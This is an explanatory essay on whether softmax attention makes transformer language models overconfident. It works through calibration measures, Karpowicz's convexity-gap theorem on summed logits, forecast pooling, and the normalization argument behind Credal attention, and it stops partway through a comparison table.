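# Does softmax attention make transformers overconfident?

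## What the question means: attention, softmax and calibration

A transformer is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use some version of it. These models often assign high probability to wrong answers. Some researchers blame softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. A transformer uses it at two points in its computation. Others blame the training text, the training objective, or the tuning that follows. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, since "softmax", "confidence" and "more than the evidence supports" each have several meanings in this literature.

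### From text to a next-token probability

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately.

For attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. The attention score between the current position and an earlier one is the dot product of the current query with the earlier key, divided by a constant. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, and the output is the average of the value vectors under those weights. Vaswani and colleagues write this for all positions at once:

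$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V are matrices of the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so keys of 64 entries give raw scores with a typical size of 8. Scores that large would put nearly all the weight on one position and leave almost no gradient for training. Language models also set the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so those positions get zero weight.

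Softmax exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the results are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing the scores by a temperature first changes how sharp the result is. A temperature of 2 flattens it to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and a temperature of 0.5 sharpens it to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

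Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel (eight in the original transformer), each with its own queries, keys and values. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that the usual way of combining the heads is equivalent to each head adding its own vector to a running total. This total, called the residual stream, is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all layers so far. After the last layer, a matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax, called the output softmax, converts the logits into next-token probabilities.

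*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) works through these steps in a toy transformer with two heads and six tokens. The input is "The quick brown". At the last position both heads have scores of 0, 0 and 0.71, so both give weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, with half the weight on "brown". In one head the value vector for "brown" has size 3 and points towards "fox", which adds 1.5 to the logit of "fox". In the other it has size 1.2 and points towards "dog", which adds 0.6 to the logit of "dog". After the input vector and the feed-forward part add their contributions, the output softmax gives "fox" 0.316, "brown" 0.265 and "dog" 0.145. The two heads thus have identical attention weights but raise the logits of different words by different amounts. An attention weight is a share in an average, and the probability the model gives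 an answer also depends on the value vectors, the input vector and the feed-forward part.

Adding up contributions is less simple in a model with many layers than in the toy model. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that later layers respond non-linearly to earlier contributions, and that normalization steps rescale the running total. Changing one early contribution therefore changes later ones too. The logits depend linearly only on the final vector at the last layer, so it is risky to treat an early head's output as a fixed contribution to the logits.

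### One function in two places

The softmax inside attention spreads weight over positions in the text, and the output softmax spreads probability over the vocabulary. The training objective compares the output probabilities with the token that came next, but it has no target values for the attention weights.

People often apply arguments about one of these softmaxes to the other. *Credal Transformer* (Ji, Song and Huang, 2025) argues that softmax attention collapses ambiguous scores into a single distribution at every layer, and infers that the lost uncertainty builds up into overconfident predictions. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (Kumar and Sarawagi, 2019) makes a narrower conjecture, that averaging the inputs discards whatever uncertainty the attention weights held. Both arguments depend on a link between attention and output confidence, which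 has to be tested empirically, because a head can pass on a vector that flattens or sharpens the logits whether its weight is all on one position or spread evenly.

The complaint about the output softmax does not depend on attention. In *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022) cite earlier work that found softmax probabilities too high for the predicted class. They compared softmax with a more compute-intensive method that averages many passes with random parts of the network switched off. On a set of news articles in 20 categories, the two methods were about equally well calibrated, though plain softmax was more confident on average. One of their two networks, a convolutional network on fixed word vectors, had no attention, and it showed larger gaps between confidence and accuracy than the transformer-based one.

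### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) uses the common example of weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy on the same answers. If it gives 100 answers at 90 percent confidence and 70 of them are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on those answers.

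The most common summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts N answers into M groups (bins) of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The 100 answers above have an ECE of 0.20. Adding 300 answers at 60 percent confidence, of which 180 are right, lowers the ECE of the whole set to 0.05, though confidence in the first 100 is as inflated as before. ECE also takes the absolute value of each gap, so a model that gives 100 answers at 70 percent confidence and gets 90 right would score 0.20 as well, even though it is underconfident. A high ECE therefore shows miscalibration, but identifying it as overconfidence requires checking the sign of the gaps.

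Calibration is also separate from accuracy. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its wrong answers. They add that ECE depends on how the bins are drawn. They also found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so outsiders have to measure calibration themselves.

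Concern about neural network calibration predates large language models. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration had worsened as accuracy improved, and that it was strongly affected by model capacity, normalization and regularization, which involve both architecture and training. The best simple fix was often temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen after training. This doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so accuracy stays the same.

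### Token, answer and stated confidence

A language model's confidence can mean the probability of a token or the probability of an answer. Token probability is the probability that the output softmax assigns to one next token. In a multiple-choice test where the answer is one letter, that letter's token probability is also the probability of the answer. In open-ended text the two can differ, because the same answer can be worded in several ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking a model for the capital of France. The model might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If those replies had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the answer Paris would have a probability of 0.9, although no single wording would exceed 0.5. Nakkiran and colleagues estimate answer probability by sampling many replies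 and grouping them by meaning.

Stated confidence is the number a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. *ConfTuner* (2025) observes that "Confidence: 80%" is a sequence of tokens, and that standard training does not teach models to match that sequence to their accuracy. A model could write "80%" with a token probability of 0.99 or 0.3. Any effect of softmax on stated confidence is therefore indirect.

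These measures can disagree badly. On a multiple-choice test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two were about equal. Even token probability shifts with the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed and changed only the prompt before it, for five open models on four sets of questions. After a bare question, token confidence averaged 0.149 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After the prompt that had originally produced the answers, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. Because the prompt alone can make a model look underconfident or overconfident, there is reason to be wary of any study that reports a single figure without describing its prompt.

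### Being overconfident and being wrong

Much of the literature is about hallucination, a loose term for plausible false statements, and moves on to overconfidence without distinguishing the two. A model that answers 100 obscure questions at 30 percent confidence and gets 30 right has made 70 errors but is perfectly calibrated. Overconfidence shows only across a group of answers. A single false answer at 90 percent confidence is little evidence of it, since a calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives at that confidence.

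Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove a formal version of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. For arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from the rest of the training data, a calibrated model must produce falsehoods at a rate close to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in that data. The result holds for any architecture, even if the training data contains no errors. Conversely, Karpowicz points out that a model can be overconfident in a correct answer, such as a lucky guess. Counting false statements therefore cannot show whether softmax inflates confidence.

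### More than which evidence?

A model is overconfident when it is more confident in its answer than the evidence justifies, which can mean at least three things.

Judged against accuracy, a model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds the fraction of its answers that are correct. This is the ordinary sense of calibration, and anyone with an answer key can check it.

On the Bayesian reading, confidence is too high when it exceeds what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same input. Such a reasoner does not settle on one set of network weights ω. It averages the predictions of all possible settings, each counted by how plausible the data D make it:

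$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,\omega)\,p(\omega\mid D)\,d\omega$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a large network, so researchers approximate it or build artificial tasks whose ideal answer they know. A model's confidence can match its accuracy on average and still differ from the ideal answer on individual questions. Suppose the input supports 95 percent confidence on half of the questions and 45 percent on the rest, and the model reports 70 percent on all of them. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence on the harder half is 25 points too high.

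The component reading comes from Karpowicz and compares the model's final confidence with what each of its parts supplied. It needs no answer key, but a final confidence that exceeds what any part supplied is not always a mistake. Suppose an answer starts at 50 percent and each of two independent clues would alone raise it to 80 percent. By Bayes' rule, each clue multiplies the odds by 4, so together they give odds of 16 to 1, or about 94 percent, which is correct even though it is more than either clue supplied. If one clue only repeats the other, the correct figure is 80 percent and 94 is too high. The component reading also depends on how one divides the model into parts. Karpowicz notes that merging two parts on paper changes the measured excess but not the model's output.

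### How strong a claim "structural" makes

People who call overconfidence structural may mean that the architecture forces it for every setting of the weights, that it tends to arise under ordinary training, or only that it can happen.

On the accuracy reading, softmax attention does not force a transformer to be overconfident, because there are counterexamples. If the matrix that produces the logits is zero, every token gets the same low probability whatever the attention weights are, and a random guess would be right exactly that often. Kumar and Sarawagi found a trained counterexample when they measured six translation systems. The only transformer was slightly underconfident, while the other five systems were overconfident. The transformer had been trained on targets that gave the correct token a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. A claim about every setting of the weights can therefore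 be true only on the component reading.

The substantive claim is that softmax attention tends to make transformers overconfident. Showing that overconfidence can happen establishes little, because multiplying all the logits by ten will make almost any network overconfident, with or without attention. Testing for a tendency means comparing ordinary trained models with models that differ in the suspected part and in as little else as possible.

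### Four explanations

Karpowicz gives the fullest version of the argument from convexity, which is that adding up the contributions of many components before a softmax creates confidence that none of them supplied, because the normalizing term of softmax is a convex function. Ji and colleagues argue from normalization that attention weights hide how strong the evidence was, since they must sum to one whether the matches were good or poor. A third explanation concerns the data and the training objective. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that next-word training produces errors on facts with little repeated support, and that scoring models on accuracy alone then rewards them for guessing. The last explanation is post-training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a model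 towards answers that people prefer. Its supporters cite calibration charts for GPT-4, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), that show the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it.

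## The argument from convexity: adding up internal votes creates unearned confidence

Karpowicz treats adding up logits as an auction in which a transformer's components bid to influence the answer, and argues that the combined answer has more confidence than the bids supplied. The current version of the paper proves three separate impossibility theorems, about summed logits, averaged forecasts and the auction itself. Only the first describes how a transformer computes its output, so the argument depends mostly on what that theorem measures.

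### Adding logits multiplies probabilities

Karpowicz calls each separately counted contribution to the logits a channel. Channel c gives token y a logit $l_y^{(c)}$, and the m channels add up to the final logit $L_y$. To compare a channel with the final answer, Karpowicz passes its logits through a softmax of their own:

$$\pi_y^{(c)}=\frac{e^{l_y^{(c)}}}{Z_c},\qquad Z_c=\sum_{y}e^{l_y^{(c)}}$$

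This is the distribution the model would output if channel c were the only one. The model never computes it, and Karpowicz notes that a channel need not produce a forecast of its own, so saying that a head "gives A 80 percent" is shorthand for the size of its contribution to the logits.

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so adding logits amounts to multiplying the channels' probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to one:

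$$\Pi_y=\frac{\prod_c \pi_y^{(c)}}{\sum_{k}\prod_c \pi_k^{(c)}}$$

Here Π is the model's output. This rule is called a product of experts, which Karpowicz credits to Hinton (2002). Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and two heads that each give A 80 percent. The products are 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for A and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for B. Normalizing gives A 0.64/0.68, or 94.1 percent. Averaging the two heads would have kept A at 80 percent. The intuition behind the argument is that multiplication can produce more confidence than any channel had.

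This rule is closely related to the logarithmic opinion pool in statistics, which raises each forecast to a power, its weight, before multiplying. The usual justification for that pool is external Bayesianity, the property that updating every forecast on a shared clue and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and updating once. The logarithmic pool has this property if its weights sum to one. In a transformer every channel has weight 1, so the weights sum to m and, as Karpowicz points out, evidence that all the channels share counts m times. With two channels, a shared clue that should multiply the odds of A over B by 4 would multiply them by 16.

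### The gap is positive for every network

Karpowicz's theorem expresses the excess as an account that fails to balance. Let y\* be the token that actually comes next. Each channel is charged its log loss, $-\log\pi_{y^*}^{(c)}$, which is large if the channel gave y\* a low probability. The output's own log loss is then subtracted from the total. Writing out the softmaxes, the logits of y\* cancel, because the channels' logits for y\* add up to the final one. Only the normalizers remain:

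$$\Gamma=\sum_{c=1}^{m}\log Z_c-\log Z$$

Karpowicz shows that the gap Γ is positive whenever there are at least two channels and two tokens. Expanding the product of all the $Z_c$ gives one positive term for every way of picking one token from each channel. Z, the normalizer of the summed logits, contains only the terms in which every channel picks the same token, so it is smaller than the product.

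In the example, each head can have logits of log 4 for A and 0 for B, so both normalizers are 5. Their product is 25, the sum of 16, 4, 4 and 1. Summing the logits keeps only the 16 and the 1, so Z is 17 and the gap is log(25/17), or 0.386.

The same algebra gives the gap a plain meaning. If one drew a token at random from each channel's distribution, independently, the chance that all the draws matched would be

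$$\sum_y\prod_c\pi_y^{(c)}=\frac{Z}{\prod_c Z_c}=e^{-\Gamma}$$

For two heads at 80 percent, this chance is 0.68, and −log 0.68 is 0.386. The gap is positive because independent draws do not always match.

Because y\* cancels, the gap is the same whether the model is right or wrong. If A comes next, each head has a loss of 0.223 and the output has a loss of 0.061. If B comes next, each head has a loss of 1.609 and the output has a loss of 2.833. In both cases, the heads' total loss minus the output's loss is 0.386. The gap therefore cannot measure overconfidence in the ordinary sense, which depends on accuracy.

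### A floor and a disagreement term

Karpowicz uses convexity when splitting the gap into two parts, not when proving that the gap is positive. Log-sum-exp (LSE) is the logarithm of the sum of exponentiated logits, so $\log Z_c$ is the LSE of channel c. LSE is convex, meaning that its value at the average of several points is at most the average of its values at those points. This follows because its second derivative along any direction is the variance of that direction's entries under the softmax probabilities, and a variance is never negative.

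Adding and subtracting m times the LSE of the average channel gives

$$\Gamma=\underbrace{\sum_{c}\text{LSE}(l^{(c)})-m\,\text{LSE}\!\left(\frac{L}{m}\right)}_{D}+\underbrace{m\,\text{LSE}\!\left(\frac{L}{m}\right)-\text{LSE}(L)}_{\text{floor}}$$

D cannot be negative, by the statement about averages just given (Jensen's inequality). It is zero exactly when all the channels have the same distribution, so it measures how much their distributions differ.

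The floor depends only on the final distribution and the number of channels. Substituting the output probabilities turns it into

$$m\log\sum_y \Pi_y^{1/m}=(m-1)\,R_{1/m}(\Pi)$$

where $R_{1/m}$ is the Rényi entropy of order 1/m, one of a family of measures of how spread out a distribution is. It is largest when all tokens are equally likely and approaches zero as one token takes all the probability. With the number of channels fixed, a less confident output therefore has a higher floor. This is the reverse of what one would want from a measure of excess confidence.

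### The "quick brown fox" example

Karpowicz counts four channels in the toy transformer from the previous section, which gives "fox" a probability of 31.6 percent. The channels are the input vector, the two attention heads and the feed-forward part. The gap is 5.563, with the floor accounting for 5.268 and disagreement for 0.295.

The floor therefore makes up about 95 percent of the gap. For comparison, suppose all four channels contributed nothing. Each of the six tokens would get 16.7 percent, the least confident output possible, and the gap would be 3 log 6, or 5.375. This is almost the same as the gap in the trained-looking example.

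The final answer is also no more confident than the most confident channel. It gives "fox" 31.6 percent, while the four channels range from 13.0 to 47.3 percent. With only the two heads, the gap is 1.837 and "fox" gets 43.5 percent, still below the 47.3 percent from the first head alone. The second head favours "dog", so multiplying by its distribution lowers the probability of "fox". Karpowicz says that the combined output need not be more confident than every channel, and that a product can flatten a distribution as easily as sharpen it.

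Karpowicz also finds that the output is not a weighted sum of the four channel distributions. This confirms that a product is not a weighted sum, but it would count against the output only if a weighted sum were the correct way to combine the evidence.

### Two heads and two tokens

Whether the summed answer is too confident depends on whether the heads use independent evidence. Suppose A and B start out equally likely, and each head uses a clue that points to the right token 80 percent of the time. If both clues point to A, the summed answer gives A a probability of 94.1 percent. As in the earlier example of two clues, this is exactly right if the clues are independent, but it is 14 points too high if both heads use the same clue.

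Evidence can also overlap partly. Suppose two heads share a clue that doubles the odds of A, and each also has a private clue that doubles them again. Each head alone still gives A 80 percent. The three separate clues make the correct odds 8 to 1, or 88.9 percent, but adding the heads' votes still gives 94.1 percent because it counts the shared clue twice.

| Evidence behind the heads | Head 1 on A | Head 2 on A | Summed output | Correct answer | D | Gap |
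|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent clues | 80% | 80% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 0 | 0.386 |
| Partly shared clues | 80% | 80% | 94.1% | 88.9% | 0 | 0.386 |
| One clue, read twice | 80% | 80% | 94.1% | 80% | 0 | 0.386 |
| One clue, read twice, with logits halved | 66.7% | 66.7% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.588 |
| Independent clues that conflict | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% | 0.446 | 1.139 |

Neither the gap nor D measures inflation. They are identical in the first three rows, although the answer is correct in one and inflated in the other two. Both are highest in the last row, where the heads favour opposite tokens and the model is correctly undecided. D is even zero in the worst case, because heads that read the same clue agree perfectly.

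Adding the votes inflates the answer when several channels draw on the same evidence, because the sum double counts it by treating their contributions as independent. A shared starting assumption has the same effect. If A is right 80 percent of the time before any clue arrives, and both heads just reproduce that figure, the sum again gives 94.1 percent.

A transformer may double-count evidence, since many heads read the same few tokens. But the architecture doesn't fix the size of each head's contribution. Suppose two heads read the same clue and each gives an answer 80 percent. Adding their logits gives 94.1 percent, but halving the logits first brings each head down to 66.7 percent and the sum to the correct 80. Training encourages this correction because the loss depends on the final distribution, not on each head's. If the answer is right 80 percent of the time, the average log loss is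 0.615 when the model gives it 94.1 percent and 0.500 when the model gives it 80. The correction also raises the convexity gap, which is the heads' total log loss minus the log loss of their combined prediction, from 0.386 to 0.588.

Karpowicz suggests that training with such a loss encourages every component to report its own beliefs truthfully. This does not follow, because in the example a head whose evidence makes A 80 percent likely should contribute less than 80 percent when another head contributes the same evidence. The theorem Karpowicz relies on applies to a forecaster whose own report is scored, but in a transformer only the combined output is scored.

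A uniform correction can still leave confidence too low on some questions and too high on others. Suppose the heads have independent clues on half of the questions and the same clue on the other half, and the network cannot distinguish the two kinds. When both heads favour A, A is right 85.7 percent of the time. A network that learns to give A 85.7 percent in these cases is calibrated on average, but its confidence is about 8 points too low where the clues are independent and 6 points too high where they are the same. Real transformers can make more specific corrections, because later layers can use the outputs of earlier heads and adjust for shared clues. How well they do this after training is an empirical question.

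### Averaging forecasts has the opposite fault

Karpowicz's theorem on mixtures covers systems that average probabilities instead of adding logits. The combined forecast is $\Pi=\sum_h\beta_h\pi^{(h)}$, with positive weights $\beta_h$ that sum to one. The account charges each forecast its weighted loss and credits the loss of the mixture. For log loss the gap is

$$\Gamma(y^*)=\sum_h\beta_h\left(-\log\pi_{y^*}^{(h)}\right)+\log\sum_h\beta_h\,\pi_{y^*}^{(h)}$$

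By Jensen's inequality, this gap is positive exactly when at least two of the forecasts assign different probabilities to the token that occurred. Unlike the gap for summed logits, it is zero when the forecasts agree on that token, even if they differ on others.

If there are two possible tokens and two equally weighted forecasts give token A 80 and 20 percent, the mixture gives it 50 percent. The forecasts' average loss is 0.916 and the mixture's loss is 0.693, a gap of 0.223 whichever token occurs. The mixture is also less confident than either forecast, since each forecast put 80 percent on one of the tokens. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest values that go into it, so a mixture cannot have sharper confidence than every one of its forecasts, although the paper's introduction describes it that way.

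In the statistical literature, mixtures typically err in the other direction, toward underconfidence. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) credits Hora (2004) with a proof that a weighted average of two different calibrated density forecasts is always uncalibrated, and credits Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), among others, with the corresponding result for discrete outcomes. In the two-clue example, when both independent clues point to A, the average is 80 percent but A is right 94.1 percent of the time, because averaging doesn't account for two sources of evidence being stronger than one.

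A short calculation shows that this holds for any two calibrated forecasts of a yes-or-no event that are not identical. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the forecasts, and let p be their simple average. For a calibrated forecast, the covariance with Y equals the forecast's own variance. For the average, the two differ:

$$\text{Cov}(p,Y)-\text{Var}(p)=\tfrac14\,\text{Var}(p_1-p_2)$$

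The right-hand side is positive unless the forecasts always differ by the same amount, which calibrated forecasts of one event can do only if they are identical. So when the average forecast rises by one point, the actual frequency of the event tends to rise by more than one point, which means the averaged forecasts are too close to the middle. In the two-clue example, the frequency rises about 1.47 points for each point the average forecast rises.

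*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives a more general version, in which the degree of underconfidence is twice the expected disagreement between the forecasts. A review, *Forecast combinations* (2022), notes that seeking out diverse forecasters helps when one wants a single best estimate but can harm a probability forecast by making the mixture too spread out. One remedy, the beta-transformed linear pool of Ranjan and Gneiting, passes the average through an adjustable curve that can push it towards 0 or 1.

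Ranjan and Gneiting's result, which Karpowicz cites and calls the mirror image of the mixture theorem, undercuts the idea that a positive gap signals unearned confidence. Averaging calibrated forecasts that disagree produces both a positive gap and too little confidence. Averaging is right when the sources share all their evidence, but otherwise it gives too little confidence. Adding logits at full strength is right for independent sources and gives too much confidence when their evidence overlaps. A transformer does not average its heads' token probabilities, as Karpowicz notes, so the mixture theorem does not describe its output. Attention averages value vectors, before token probabilities are computed.

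### The auction theorem

The most general-sounding of the three theorems comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules that lead participants to reveal their private knowledge. Karpowicz asks for four properties: components should report their knowledge truthfully, the payments between them should sum to zero, every relevant component should have a reason to take part, and the answer should be the best that the available knowledge allows. The zero sum of payments represents the conservation of information.

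The proof rests on Green and Laffont's result that if truth-telling is each participant's best choice whatever the others report, and the outcome is also the best one, then the payments must follow a formula that charges participants for their effect on everyone else. Karpowicz shows that when all the components compete over the same facts, no payments of this form can sum to zero for every possible state of their knowledge, so the four properties conflict.

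Karpowicz qualifies this result. The proof never uses the participation requirement. The conflict disappears if some available answer can express all of the relevant truth. It also disappears under a weaker standard of honesty, in which truth-telling only has to be best on average given shared prior beliefs, because the payments can then be balanced, as economists have known since the 1970s.

The link to transformers is an analogy. Attention heads have no separate payoffs, since training adjusts all of them to reduce the same loss. The theorem doesn't involve logits or softmax, and it makes no prediction about calibration. Karpowicz leaves open whether a single quantity underlies all three theorems.

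### What the theorem on summed logits covers

The gap depends on how the network is divided into channels. Merging the toy transformer's two heads into one channel leaves the output unchanged but lowers the gap from 5.563 to 3.726 and D from 0.295 to 0.238. Treating the whole network as one channel reduces the gap to zero. Listing an extra channel that contributes nothing raises the gap by log 6, or 1.79. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each such channel would add 10.8. Karpowicz proves that any quantity unaffected by merging channels can depend only on the final logits, and concludes that the gap is a diagnostic of how the network is divided, not an assessment of its answer.

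The theorem also requires the channels to add up exactly to the final logits. Most language models rescale the residual stream just before computing the logits, so their channels don't add up exactly. The rescaling commonly divides the final vector by its overall size, in which case doubling every contribution leaves the logits unchanged. For a single input, one can record the scaling factor and divide every contribution by it, so that the parts add up again. But each channel's share then depends on all the others and is no longer what that channel would have produced alone. Karpowicz therefore applies the theorem directly only to the one-block toy model, and to larger models only if someone supplies an exact decomposition.

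The accounting rule is also a choice, and Karpowicz calls it stipulated. It adds up the full loss of every channel and subtracts the output's loss once, so a surplus is built in. If the rule instead took the channels' average loss and subtracted the loss of a logarithmic pool whose weights sum to one, the gap would be D/m, which is zero whenever the channels agree. Karpowicz acknowledges that under a different accounting rule, a gap may require some disagreement.

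The softmax in the theorem is the output softmax. The proof takes the channels' logits as given, so the softmax inside attention plays no role in it. Karpowicz considers linear attention, which replaces the attention softmax with a cheaper operation, and finds that the gap remains because the output softmax is still there. The same holds for any network that sums logits. A logistic regression, which adds up one term per input feature, also has a gap. So does a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. Naive Bayes is a textbook case of overconfidence through double counting, and it doesn't use attention. Double counting may well occur in transformers, but this argument gives no reason to expect less of it in a model with a different kind of attention.

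### How the claim has changed

Earlier versions of the paper went much further, stating that "concavity of scoring functions is the mathematical source of hallucination" and presenting the gap as a direct measure of excess confidence. To show that the gap is positive, they also required that the heads' logits not be proportional to one another, which tied the gap to disagreement between heads. The current version drops that condition as unnecessary, and separating the floor from D shows that little of the gap in the example came from disagreement.

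One earlier version used the fox example to argue that a specific prediction was overconfident. Its toy model left out the input vector's contribution and gave "fox" 38 percent. The two heads gave it about 48 and 15 percent, which average to 31. Karpowicz reasoned that, with no grounds for trusting one head over the other, the evidence could support at most the average, and that the other 7 points were an artifact of softmax.

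This is the clearest statement of the idea that adding up votes creates unearned confidence, but it depends entirely on taking the average as the standard. Ranjan and Gneiting showed that the average is too cautious when calibrated forecasts rest on different evidence. The 38 percent also included the feed-forward contribution, which the comparison with the two heads left out, and it was lower than the first head's own 48 percent. The current version no longer calls the prediction a hallucination. It counts all four channels and says that the gap cannot show whether the evidence supports an answer. The abstract still uses the phrase "unearned confidence", but the theorem on summed logits proves only that the two sides of the stipulated accounting are unequal.

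## The argument from normalization: attention weights hide how strong the evidence is

The argument from normalization is about the softmax inside attention, which the convexity argument doesn't involve. Attention weights must sum to one, so they show which positions match the current one best, but not whether any matches well. Later layers then receive the same kind of vector whether the evidence was strong or weak, so the final answer may be more confident than it should be.

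### A full unit of weight

Suppose a head has learned to match questions about birth dates with dates in the text. If the text contains no dates, the head's weights still sum to one, and its output is an average of the value vectors of unrelated words. Nakanishi (2026) argues in *Screening Is Enough* that softmax distributes a fixed amount of weight, so a key's apparent relevance depends on the other keys, and softmax cannot reject every key. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that exponentiating the scores can concentrate weight on a few tokens.

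This constraint can make predictions worse. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses heads that have to find one informative token. In one of its settings, the error of ordinary softmax levels off as the signal gets stronger. Error is lower when a constant is added to the denominator, or when weights are normalized across heads so that the heads with the best matches count most. However, prediction error can fall without any change in calibration.

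### Softmax ignores a constant shift

Adding the same number c to every score multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, which cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_j+c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k+c}}=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Four scores of −5 therefore give each position a weight of 0.25, and so do four scores of +5. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) states that lowering all the scores together cannot reduce their total weight. Adding the same amount to uneven scores also leaves each weight unchanged. Scores of −5, −5, −5 and −1 give the last position a weight of 0.948, and so do scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5. A weight near one means only that its position scored well above the rest.

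For each head and each query, the weights lose exactly one number. If $a_j$ is the weight of position j, then

$$s_j=\log a_j+\text{LSE}(s)$$

so anyone who knew the weights and the log-sum-exp could recover every score. The log-sum-exp is −3.61 for the four scores of −5 and 6.39 for the four scores of +5.

Normalization also hides repeated evidence. Yu and Ha (2026), in *What Softmax Throws Away*, point out that if a pattern of scores and values occurs r times instead of once, the weighted sum and the denominator both grow r-fold, so the average stays the same. Only the log-sum-exp changes, increasing by log r. As with the two clues in the previous section, hiding the repetition is a fault only if the repeats are independent.

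The output softmax discards the same number, which can be informative there. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives the example of an image classifier whose confidence was 1.0 on a familiar kind of image and 0.99 on one from a different dataset. The log-sum-exp of the logits was 11.19 for the familiar image and 7.11 for the other.

The number lost in normalization may not measure the strength of evidence in attention. Adding one fixed vector to every key shifts all the scores for a given query equally, so the model's output doesn't change. Two models can therefore always give identical answers even if, for the same query, one has scores around −5 and the other around +5. Only differences between scores affect the loss, so ordinary training does not tie a high score to a good match in absolute terms.

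### The Credal Transformer

Ji and colleagues make the strongest claim, in a workshop paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025. They call the effect "Artificial Certainty", but their argument depends on a build-up from layer to layer that they neither derive nor measure. They also write that softmax forces a definite choice among ambiguous scores. This is inaccurate, because softmax gives equal scores equal weights. It does remove the overall level of the scores.

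Their replacement treats each score as an amount of evidence. It uses a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of weights that sum to one. The distribution has one parameter per position, and the larger the parameters, the more tightly it concentrates around its mean. For L positions the calculation is

$$e_j=\exp(s_j),\qquad \alpha_j=e_j+1,\qquad \hat a_j=\frac{\alpha_j}{\sum_k\alpha_k},\qquad U=\frac{L}{\sum_k\alpha_k}$$

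Here $e_j$ is the evidence for position j, $\alpha_j$ is its Dirichlet parameter, and the new attention weight $\hat a_j$ is the mean of the distribution. U is the uncertainty, which is close to 1 when there is almost no evidence and close to 0 when there is a lot.

With four scores of −5, each position has evidence of 0.0067, the parameters add up to 4.03, and U is 0.993. With four scores of +5, each has evidence of 148.4, the parameters add up to 597.7, and U is 0.007. U distinguishes the two cases, but the softmax weights are 0.25 in both, so the head's output is the same. The difference affects the answer only if another part of the system uses U. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their model mainly uses U to inform decisions at the output, such as whether to abstain, and leave its use inside the network to future work.

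U also measures only the total amount of evidence. Four scores of +5 are strong evidence for four different positions, and U is almost zero, although Ji and colleagues write that conflicting evidence makes the distribution diffuse. For evidential methods, *probly* (2026) uses U to measure lack of evidence and the entropy of the mean to measure total uncertainty. With four equal scores, the entropy is at its maximum whether the scores are high or low.

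### A blend with uniform weights

Without the added 1, the mean of the Dirichlet distribution would be the ordinary softmax weights. With it, a line of algebra gives

$$\hat a_j=(1-U)\,a_j+U\cdot\frac{1}{L}$$

Credal attention therefore mixes softmax weights with equal weights, where U is the equal weights' share of the mixture. The resulting weights still sum to one.

| Scores | Softmax weight on the highest score | Credal weight on the highest score | U |
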